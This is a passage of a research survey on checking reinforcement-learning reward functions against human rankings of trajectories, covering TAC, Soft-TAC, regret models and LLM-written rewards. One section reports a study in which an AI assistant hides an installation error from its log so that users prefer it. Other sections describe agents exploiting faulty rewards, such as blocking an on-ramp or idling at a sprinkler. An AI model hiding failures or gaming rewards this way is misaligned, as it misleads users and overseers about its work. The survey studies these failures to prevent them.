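Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and a suitable reward function had to give these policies equal value and every other policy less. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, so the problem also occurs outside contrived examples. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A reward function that passes in one town may therefore need more than new weights to work in another.

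Other limits concern what people value, and a better record of the past does not always remove them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when a reward function can express tasks with several objectives, tasks with a particular attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task requires a robot to always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating an objective and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

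Before writing a reward function, a designer can check whether any reward function could express a given set of judgements about trajectories. Abel and colleagues treat the reward for each state and action as an unknown, so each judgement becomes a linear inequality. They then use a linear program to search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no reward function fits the judgements. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

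The program cannot show why the judgements conflict. The state may leave out something people care about, as in the medicine example, or someone may have judged a pair wrongly. A single mistake can rule out every reward function, including the correct one.

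## Studies of the people who design rewards and supply the judgements

The audit covered finished reward functions, so it could not show how their designers had arrived at them. Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour to write a reward function and train an agent in Hungry-Thirsty, the small grid world the researchers had also used to compare learning algorithms.

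### Rewards written one situation at a time

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step. On every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to be fed for as many of a run's 200 steps as possible. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

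A correct reward can be as simple as 1 for every step on which the agent is fed and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, yet 97 per cent of the participants added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it fed the agent as well as the best policy for the correct reward did. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. Participants had been asked to write a reward that worked in every layout, so 16 of them, or 53 per cent, failed to encode the task.

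The researchers also analysed what the participants said while they worked. Most (83 per cent) ranked the four situations by desirability, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, the best situation, and −1 to being both hungry and thirsty. Avoiding thirst seemed more important to this participant than avoiding hunger, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being fed but thirsty got −0.35. The order is sensible, but according to Booth and colleagues the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

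A pairwise test would have caught the mistake. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent that starts at the water, hungry but not thirsty, could walk nine steps to the food, eat for ten steps, become thirsty and walk nine steps back. That trip returns about 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7. Seven such trips nearly fill a run and return about 26, whereas staying at the water for the whole run, without ever eating, returns 60. Even the 26 is generous, since thirst usually comes sooner. With the food only three steps away, twelve trips return about 95, more than staying at the water, so a designer who tested only that layout would have missed the mistake.

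The failure rate depends on the set-up. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, and 8 failed. Booth and colleagues then shrank the grid to 4 × 4, and 8 of the remaining 18 failed. The check also used each participant's own discount factor, so some failures may come from the discount factor rather than the four numbers. The designers of the ten best-performing agents received a $10 bonus, which gave participants a reason to care more about fast learning than about defining the task correctly. Still, a real driving reward has many more than four numbers that a designer could set incorrectly.

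Participants who used trial and error did not reliably submit the best reward they had tried. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that kept the agent fed for an average of 138,092 steps during training and submitted one that averaged 1,031. However, a discarded reward needed a lead of only 20,000 steps out of a million, with any one of the three algorithms, to count as better.

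### A score for partial agreement

Booth and colleagues could count failures because Hungry-Thirsty has an exact measure of success, which most real tasks lack. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simplified driving task without such a measure. The study instead used seven checks on the resulting behaviour, including whether the car collided, left the track or stopped, and checks of this kind require a policy to observe.

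The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs only a person's ranking of some trajectories or lotteries. Muslimani and colleagues define it by comparing that ranking, pair by pair, with the ranking by expected return:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

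Their example uses the driving returns from earlier: 10 for arriving, 4 for the lottery with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A person would probably rank parking above the lottery, though its return is lower. Four items make six pairs, and the two rankings differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The same arithmetic shows how the score responds as the designer changes the return of a crash.

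| Return of a crash | Expected return of the lottery | Pairs right | Pairs tied | Pairs wrong | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reward in the first row ranks a crash above a parked car, yet it still scores above zero. The reward in the last row has a perfect score, but it ranks a car that crashes once in 12 drives above one that stays parked. The score covers only the items in the list, which has no lottery with a risk that small.

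Because the score counts every pair equally, it can hide a serious fault. Suppose the four trajectories are a prompt arrival, an arrival one minute late, a parked car and a crash. A reward function that swaps the two arrivals scores 0.67, and so does one that swaps the parked car and the crash. A single reversal lowers the score less in a longer list. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward function that misorders only the crash and the parked car scores 64/66, or 0.97. A designer who uses the score should therefore also read the list of failed pairs.

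### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the TAC helps people choose a reward function. They gave eleven practitioners, most of whom had taken graduate courses in the field, a ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories. The ranking supposedly came from a domain expert. The practitioners then repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions under three conditions. In one, they saw only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories, with video clips. In another, they also saw the TAC of each reward function, and in the third, they saw the TAC and a plot of where the rankings differed.

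| Help given | Better reward chosen | Mean workload rating (1 to 7) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
| TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The "better" reward was the one that produced better-trained agents. Both improvements in choice were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The times also do not include the work of producing the ranking, which somebody has to do in practice.

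The 65 per cent figure is worse than it looks, because in most pairs one reward was much better than the other. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for an average of one to two steps per run, compared with about 30 to 50 for agents trained on the better one. Without help, more than half of the participants did no better than chance at picking the better reward.

The researchers generated the ranking of trajectories from the task's own measure of success, not from an expert's judgement, and then used the same measure to decide which reward was better. This gave the score an advantage that it would not have on a new task. The study therefore shows that practitioners can make good use of a correct ranking, but it does not test whether people can supply one.

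A person can rank 12 trajectories, so it matters whether 12 are enough to score a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions with small sets of trajectories and with a set of 1,200, and repeated this 50 times for each size. The scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and the correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories.

This result also depended on knowing the right answer, because the researchers picked four trajectories each from low, medium and high scorers, which a tester cannot do without a measure of success. All the trajectories came from one layout, with food and water in adjacent corners. Most of the faulty rewards in the earlier study worked in that kind of layout, so even 1,200 trajectories from it would not be a good test of how a reward works in the harder layouts.

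### Tuning a reward with the score in view

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. This time the judgements came from a person, one of the authors, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. The participants saw 15 of these pairs.

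Both groups could change the weights as often as they liked and immediately see each trajectory's new return. The five people in the control group could therefore check every pair themselves. The six in the other group also saw the TAC. When a participant was satisfied, the researchers trained agents on the final weights and measured how often the agents touched down on the pad with at least one leg.

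| Group | People | Landing success | Standard error | Average number of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 |
| Returns and TAC | 6 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 44 |

The difference is large but uncertain. The paper gives a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, which would roughly double in a two-sided one. The control group's five success rates had an average of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Since each rate is between 0 and 1, the standard error can be that large only if one person's reward nearly always led to a landing and the other four people's almost never did. If one more control participant had found a good reward, the average would have been about 0.40.

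Both groups saw the returns for every pair, so the experiment isolates the effect of the summary score. It does not measure how much the pairwise comparisons themselves helped, because both groups had them. A plausible reason the score helps is that a person changing eight weights loses track of 15 separate comparisons, while a single number shows at once whether the last change was an improvement. Participants who saw the score also rated the work as less demanding.

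Using such a score to guide reward design carries a risk because, with eight weights and 15 pairs, many different rewards can reach the same score, including some that would fail on a sixteenth pair. The landing test gives some reassurance because it measured behaviour outside the 15 pairs, but it covered only the goal participants had been told to put first. The process was still slow, so the same paper goes on to train reward models directly on a version of the score.

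### What people judge when they watch a short segment

All of these uses of the score take the person's ranking as given. Systems that learn rewards from short segments often assume that people compare the summed rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests a different account, in which people judge how good the decisions in a segment were. It measures this by the segment's regret:

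regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the best return an agent could get from a given state. Regret is zero if the agent did as well as possible from its starting state, and it grows with every mistake.

The paper's example is a pair of clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. To add our own numbers, suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −50 for a crash, and a car that is out of danger can still earn 10.

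| | Car heads for the wall | Car escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 10 | 9 |
| Sum of rewards | 0 | −1 |
| V(end) | −50 | 10 |
| Regret | 60 | 0 |

The car that is about to crash has a higher sum of rewards (0) than the car that escaped (−1). Most people would prefer the car that escaped, which also ranks higher when the two are compared by regret.

To see which account fits real answers, the researchers taught 50 people a delivery game, including the dollar value of each event, and collected 1,812 of their preferences between segments. A model based on regret predicted the answers better than one based on summed reward, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to choose the segment that left the vehicle better placed.

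The advantage is modest. A loss of 0.57 means the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for summed reward. Answers of "same" lower both figures, because neither model can predict them better than a coin toss. People in this experiment also knew the true rewards, which is rare elsewhere.

The two accounts give the same answer for complete trajectories if nothing in the task is random. When both trajectories start in the same state and run to a real ending, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so they differ in regret by exactly as much as they differ in return. This is a good reason to test a reward function with whole trajectories, because it does not matter which of the two ways people judge them.

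The same problem can arise with complete trajectories when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one driver overtakes on a blind bend and arrives safely, and another drives carefully and is killed by a falling tree. A reward function that correctly penalizes death will rank the first drive higher, because the return depends only on what happened. Someone who judges outcomes will agree, but someone who judges decisions will prefer the second drive and wrongly count the ranking as a fault. The tester can avoid this by asking about lotteries, such as everything that might follow from overtaking on that bend.

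### How the question changes the answer

Another option is to guide what people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the same delivery game. When they displayed each segment's summed reward or its regret to groups of about 40 people, the answers agreed more with the figure shown, although nobody had told people to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the two figures had a similar effect, in groups of ten.

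The training did not always carry over to a new game. People taught to use summed reward still used it, but people taught to use regret gave answers that matched regret no better than an untrained group's did. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired the participants. The untrained group's answers also already matched regret closely, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question had a smaller effect. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the decision-making question again had no significant effect. The researchers added the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to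 where the vehicle ended up as well as to the rewards in the segment, but its only significant effect was to move answers towards regret.

The groups are too small to show which wording is best. But the results suggest that two testers collecting rankings of the same trajectories for a pairwise test could get different answers if they worded the question differently. A tester who wants to know about outcomes should ask about them explicitly, and should report the wording with the result.

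### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who lack the relevant facts can misjudge a pair of trajectories even when the question is clear. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software for a user. The installation fails in two runs, but the log shows an error in only one of them because the assistant hid the message in the other. Someone who reads only the logs prefers the run with the hidden message.

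Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees no error thinks it 80 per cent likely that the assistant changed nothing and 20 per cent likely that it hid a failure. The user therefore values the run with the clean log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1 and the run with the visible error at −5, although both runs are actually worth −5.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on such judgements leads to trouble in general. For each run, let E⁺ be the amount by which people overestimate its return and E⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it. Then

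apparent return = true return + E⁺ − E⁻

Training on people's choices favours the policy with the highest apparent return. If that policy has a lower true return than the best policy, it can look as good or better only if its average E⁺ − E⁻ is higher, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification" when the agent gives up some true return to make a better impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. The proof assumes that the same run always looks the same to the judge, and that people are otherwise fairly rational.

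The same ignorance can make a sound reward function look faulty in a pairwise test. A correct reward function ranks the two failed installations equally, or ranks the one with the hidden error lower. The user ranks that one higher, so the tester records a failure. If the designer then changes the reward function to match the user's ranking, it will reward the assistant for hiding errors.

Describing the trajectories in words and numbers can help. A video of the care robot did not show how hard it pressed on the patient's arm, but a tester can state the force. This works only for things that somebody has measured and thought to mention, and the tester has to write the description before knowing which details will matter.

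### When people disagree

Even well-informed people may want different things. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research on language models in which raters given the same written principles judged differently, and in which people overrode their own preferences to teach the system a norm. The two studies of the TAC each used a single ranking, and both papers leave the use of several experts to future work. So there is little direct evidence on how a pairwise test performs when stakeholders disagree.

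In the 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues also wanted a car in a racing game to drive in two styles, an aggressive one with more collisions and a timid one with fewer. Part of the difficulty is logical, because a single reward function cannot rank the same races correctly for both styles.

A majority vote does not always produce a usable ranking either. Suppose three stakeholders rank a fast, a smooth and a cheap trip.

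| Stakeholder | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast | Smooth | Cheap |
| B | Smooth | Cheap | Fast |
| C | Cheap | Fast | Smooth |

Two of the three people prefer fast to smooth, two prefer smooth to cheap, and two prefer cheap to fast. Each person is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. Returns are numbers, so they cannot be ordered in a circle, and every reward function gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. If we treat the majority's choices as the human ranking, the TAC cannot exceed 0.33. The TAC's definition excludes this case by assuming that human preferences are not circular.

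A tester can avoid most of these disputes by using only pairs like the crash and the parked car, where both trajectories are complete, the relevant facts are given, and hardly anyone needs to think about the answer. Knox and colleagues assumed that people would agree on their pairs and didn't measure whether they did. That assumption seems safe for ordinary driving but less safe for the racing game.

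Judges need to pay attention even when the better trajectory in a pair is obvious. In the delivery game, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* discarded the answers of anyone who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, treating that preference as a sign that the person had misunderstood the task or was not paying attention. This is reasonable when the experimenter has set the rewards, but a tester who doesn't know the right reward function has to be more careful, because discarding every surprising answer would also discard any real disagreement.

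The larger limitation is that a designer can learn little about acceptable risk from pairs on which everyone agrees. A passenger who accepts one crash in 100,000 drives and a regulator who accepts one in a million both prefer the parked car to the crash. They disagree only about lotteries whose crash risk falls between their two limits, and the designer would need those comparisons to choose the penalty.

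## What happens when agents are trained on rewards that were tested

Testing whether a reward function agrees with people about pairs of trajectories is worthwhile only if the result predicts something about how an agent trained on that function will behave. The most direct evidence comes from a racing game, where researchers scored reward functions, trained agents on them, and checked whether the scores predicted which agents would be better.

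### A filter for racing rewards

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. Their deliberately vague instruction was to win races, obey the rules of motorsport and show good sportsmanship. In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter calculated each one's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures agreement over a set of pairs from −1 to 1, and only the top five went on to training. GPT-4.1 then compared the five trained agents in all ten possible pairs, using driving data and video. One of the researchers commented on the best agent, and GPT-4o used the comments to write the next ten reward functions. In later rounds, the filter also used the ten new comparisons.

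Ma and colleagues ran the full system ten times, for four rounds each, and compared the final agents with GT Sophy, an agent from Sony AI that had beaten top human players. All ten agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track based on GT Sophy's driving, and three finished higher on average than GT Sophy. A simpler version, which wrote one reward function per round and trained one agent on it, produced eight agents within the limits and one that beat GT Sophy. This difference doesn't show that the filter helped, because the full system also trained five agents per round and kept the best.

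To test the filter on its own, Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 comparisons from all ten runs. For each pair of trained agents, they checked whether the reward function with the higher score had produced the agent that GPT-4.1 preferred. They repeated this with scores computed from random subsets of the comparisons. The scores predicted the preferred agent comfortably better than guessing only once the subsets reached about 100 comparisons.

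The filter never had that many. It had none in the first round, so its choice of five was arbitrary. It had 10 in the second round and 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

Ten comparisons are too few to rank two reward functions reliably. Suppose one agrees with the judge on 70 per cent of all possible pairs and the other on 60 per cent. If we draw ten pairs independently for each, the better one scores higher only about 60 per cent of the time, the worse one scores higher about 24 per cent of the time, and they tie otherwise. With 100 pairs each, the better one scores higher about 92 per cent of the time.

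The real situation was less favourable, because each round's ten comparisons came from only five drives. If a consistent judge prefers drive A to B and B to C, its preference for A over C adds no information. The judge, GPT-4.1, also made mistakes. It agreed with people who knew the game on 74 per cent of pairs, while those people agreed with one another on 79 per cent. A reward function that exactly matched one of these people's preferences would therefore score only about 0.48 against GPT-4.1's answers.

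Even the figure of 100 may be optimistic. Ma and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted 400 comparisons, but they computed the scores from subsets of those same comparisons. In practice, a filter has to predict the behaviour of agents that nobody has trained yet.

Twelve trajectories were enough to score rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, but they made 66 pairs and were chosen to cover a wide range of performance. The racing drives all came from agents trained to win, so many of the pairs were probably close in performance.

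With five agents per round, collecting 100 comparisons takes ten rounds and 50 training runs, which defeats the purpose of a filter meant to save training. Fully training one agent took about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and the shortened runs in each round took a fifth as long. A designer would do better to collect the comparisons beforehand, as Ma and colleagues suggest when they propose starting from an initial set. The comparisons could come from recorded races, for example, and can be reused for any number of candidate rewards.

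### Successful runs above failed ones

Comparisons take less work to collect for tasks with a clear finish, because the simulator can report whether a run succeeded. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such comparisons in a system called CARD. GPT-4 writes a first reward function, and CARD trains an agent on it and stores the successful and failed runs. GPT-4 then revises the reward function. Before training again, CARD checks how often the revised version scores successful runs higher than failed ones. It goes ahead with training only if this share is above 0.8. Otherwise, it sends GPT-4 the share and the details of two runs so that GPT-4 can try again.

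Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning a tap. On ten of them, the agents did about as well as, or better than, agents trained on rewards written by experts. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, against 663,000 for Eureka, which trains on every candidate reward. That difference comes mostly from querying the language model 3 times instead of 96, so it does not measure how much training the check avoided.

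In one task, a robot had to unlock a door. GPT-4's first revision of the reward function, based on training results alone, made no difference. For the second, GPT-4 also received feedback that successful runs should score higher than failed ones. It added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply. When the researchers removed this kind of feedback on three tasks, the results got worse, but they also got worse without the other kinds of feedback. A third round of revision considerably lowered performance on two of the nine tasks where the researchers tried it.

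CARD's check compares the average reward per step, whereas the pairwise test compares totals. Sun and colleagues chose the average because successful runs often end early, so a long failure can accumulate more reward than a short success. But an agent maximises the total, so a reward function that gives a failure more total reward than a success has a fault that a test should find. The table compares a success that takes 20 steps with a failure that lasts 100, ignoring discounting.

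| Reward | Total, success | Total, failure | Per step, success | Per step, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step until the goal | −20 | −100 | −1 | −1 |
| Up to 1 per step for being close to the goal | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first reward function is sound but fails CARD's check because its averages tie. The second passes, even though an agent would earn four times as much reward by hovering near the goal as by finishing. A large success bonus, like the one GPT-4 added for the door, corrects both the totals and the averages, which may be why the difference between them did little harm in these tasks.

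The threshold of 0.8 also allows reversals that the pairwise test would count as failures. This is reasonable for deciding whether a training run is worth doing, but a designer should look at the remaining reversals before using the reward function for anything else. The success signal covers only what the simulator measures, so a robot that opens the drawer but breaks the handle still counts as a success.

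### Rewards trained to pass

Instead of discarding rewards that fail, a designer can train a reward model to pass. Muslimani and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper with a loss they call Soft-TAC. The score itself cannot guide training, because it changes only when a pair flips from wrong to right, and a small change to the weights usually flips nothing. Soft-TAC replaces the sudden flip with a smooth curve:

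loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

Here y is 1 if people prefer A and −1 if they prefer B. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper. With a very large α, each correctly ranked pair counts as 1 and each reversal as −1, which gives the original score.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from comparisons, penalizes a reversal more the further apart the two returns are, without limit, while the penalty under Soft-TAC levels off. With α = 1, if the model ranks a pair wrongly by 5 points, the slope of the loss is 0.99 under cross-entropy and about 0.0002 under Soft-TAC, so training with Soft-TAC barely corrects the error. Muslimani and colleagues consider this an advantage, because badly misranked pairs are often ones that a person mislabelled or that the model's features cannot explain. They prove that, for a very large α, wrong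 labels do not change the best solution as long as every label is more likely to be right than wrong.

That tolerance creates a safety risk. If a model ranks a crash far above a parked car, Soft-TAC treats the pair much like a labelling error and does little to correct it, although this is the reversal that matters most. A designer who uses the loss should check afterwards which pairs are still reversed.

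The table shows how agents performed after training on each kind of learned reward. The comparisons came from people in the first three tasks and from lap times in Gran Turismo.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing success | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
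| Gran Turismo, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Soft-TAC did at least as well as cross-entropy in every task, but only the difference in lap times was statistically significant. In the first three tasks, the agents fell far short of those trained on the task's own reward. The Hopper models were trained on about 5,700 pairs from each person, many more than anyone would check by hand, but their agents reached only 40 per cent of the return.

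In the racing experiment, the model had to learn one weight, the reward for progress along the track, from 1,429 pairs of drives ranked by lap time. Some pairs conflicted with the rest. Under cross-entropy, these pairs pulled the weight down as hard as the others pulled it up, and it settled at 0.5. Soft-TAC ignored the conflicting pairs and learned a weight of 7.0, compared with 1.0 in the game's default reward. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC weight drove faster and left fewer laps unfinished.

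The experiment with aggressive and timid racing shows how closely an agent follows the ranking behind its reward. For the aggressive style, Muslimani and colleagues ranked 79 drives by signs of aggression, including collisions and time off the track, and trained a reward model on the ranking. Agents trained with this reward model collided and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward. They did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in better positions, which is presumably what a driver hopes to gain from aggression.

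### When the check becomes the target

Passing the test means less once a reward model has trained on the test pairs. If a person writes a reward function and it then ranks 15 unseen pairs correctly, that is some evidence that the person understood the task. Adjusting a model's weights until it ranks those same pairs correctly shows mainly that the model was flexible enough to fit them.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, with correct labels and a very large α, Soft-TAC's best solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every training pair correctly. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) prove the same in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* for a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The right reward function is therefore among the best solutions for both methods, but neither method distinguishes it from the others that fit the training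 data.

The designer therefore has to keep some pairs out of training. Pairs set aside at random show whether the model has memorised its examples, but they come from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs, so they miss the same cases. It is better to write some pairs by hand that the data is unlikely to contain, such as one comparing a crash with a car that stays parked, or one comparing a direct route with 20 laps of a roundabout. If the model fails on one of these pairs and the designer adds it to the training data, the designer needs a new pair for testing.

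### Comparing trajectories that never happened

A designer who can write pairs by hand may not need recorded behaviour at all. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn rewards entirely from invented trajectories. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features and a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, the features might be the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then draws random values from these ranges, so each "trajectory" is only a list of totals.

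A typical question is whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more critical cases under looser rules. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make the choice easier. One version of the method narrows down the weights much as Shi and Knox do, but the next question is always about the pair on which the remaining reward functions disagree most.

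The researchers tried this in three domains: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving. In one version, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals. For insulin dosing aimed at the patient's health, the learned reward scored 0.85 against the reference ranking of 500 real trajectories, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For highway driving that had to balance speed against safe distances, even a very detailed description led to scores of only 0.20 with the invented pairs and 0.17 without them.

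In another version, the answers to the questions came from the reference reward instead of a person. That reward could not score invented trajectories, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of real ones. They did this with the same 500 trajectories that they used for the final scores, which gives the method an advantage it would not have in practice. The version with the language model does not have this problem.

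Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on the learned rewards, because training takes a lot of computation in these simulators, where one insulin run lasts 5,760 steps, and because their score covers the whole ranking, while a trained agent shows only what the reward function ranks near the top. Both reasons are fair, but a trained agent's behaviour will come from the top of the ranking. The 500 trajectories came from agents at various stages of training on the reference reward, so they include both clumsy and good behaviour, but none of these agents was trying to exploit the learned reward.

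A reward function that scores 0.85 can also have serious faults. The 500 trajectories make 124,750 pairs, and if there are no ties, about 9,400 of them are in the wrong order. The score does not show whether these errors involve trivial differences in cost or a patient's death. Training an agent would not settle every such question, but it would show whether the agent finds the faults.

The study also had no human participants. Nobody has tested whether a doctor can sensibly compare two treatment records that may be physically impossible, and the researchers list this as an open question. If people can, invented trajectories have an advantage for testing because they can describe extreme behaviour before any agent discovers it, provided that the list of features includes whatever goes wrong.

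### Repairing a reward after training

Training an agent on a reward function reveals faults without anyone having to imagine them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this to correct hand-written reward functions. The method trains an agent on the faulty reward function, and people compare the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be quite poor. Where the reward function ranks a pair differently from people, the method learns a correction and adds it to the original. It then trains a new agent on the corrected reward function and repeats the process.

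The researchers tested it on four tasks with known faults. A simulated judge answered the comparisons according to the true reward.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent did | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when few people were infected | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
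| Highway traffic | Rewards the average speed of all cars | Blocked the on-ramp so that no one could join | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler | Went to the sprinkler and stayed there | 361 |

The method takes the same number of trajectories from each of two policies and compares every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other, so the number of comparisons is a square. For the pandemic task, 79 trajectories from each policy give 6,241 pairs. A person with consistent preferences could supply the same information by sorting the 158 trajectories, but that takes roughly 1,000 comparisons, which is still a lot of work for one round.

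A method can correct a wrong ranking by raising the better trajectory's return or lowering the worse one's, and the choice affects what the next agent does. Under the CARLA reward, a crash halfway returns 501 and a parked car 0, so the method could raise the parked car above 501 or lower the crash below 0. Raising the parked car would bring it closer to a safe arrival, which returns 1,003, and might teach the next agent to stay parked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss that favours lowering the worse trajectory's return. Another penalty discourages changes to trajectories that the original reward already ranks correctly. When they removed both penalties, the corrected reward overvalued whatever the reference policy did, and the agents became less stable and performed worse.

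Agents trained with the full method ended up better than the reference policy in all four tasks. Over nine repetitions, the method significantly outperformed each of the four other methods for learning or correcting a reward at some point in every task except highway traffic. None of them significantly outperformed it once the comparisons had begun.

One competing method learned a reward for the tomato task from comparisons alone, without the hand-written reward. In many of its roughly 1,800 comparisons, the better agent was the one that visited more tomatoes. The method learned to reward every step onto a tomato's square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The agent trained on this reward stayed at a single tomato. The learned reward fitted the pattern in those comparisons, but the method had not learned from them to distinguish visiting many tomatoes from visiting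 one repeatedly.

Another competing method also corrected the hand-written reward, but it compared the agent's trajectories mostly with one another. Since the agent always headed for the sprinkler, the comparisons gave information only about the tomatoes on the way there. The reference policy solves this by providing a contrast, as the parked car does for the crash. A reference policy with random weights worked about as well, because the policy doesn't have to be good. Its main purpose is to behave differently from the agent.

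A targeted comparison can correct a reward error that random comparisons would take much longer to find. Suppose an agent chooses once among 100 options, and the written reward wrongly ranks option 1 highest and the best option second. The agent picks option 1, and the reference policy picks something better. Comparing these two choices once is enough to lower option 1, which leaves the best option ranked highest. If the method instead compared two random options each time, it would need 50 comparisons on average before option 1 came up.

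The same mechanism can stop too early. Once the agent does better than the reference policy, the reward function agrees with every new answer, and nothing pushes the agent towards an even better option that neither policy has tried. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but not that it is the best possible. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, compares every trajectory the two policies can produce, and answers based on how good the decisions were, measured by regret. The experiments instead used noisy answers based on returns.

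In the tomato task, the method tolerated slightly noisier answers from the judge but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise. Doubling it means that a judge who had ranked a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time would do so only 75 per cent of the time. The method also needs a reasonable reward function to start from, and it did not reach near-optimal performance when the researchers gave it a random one.

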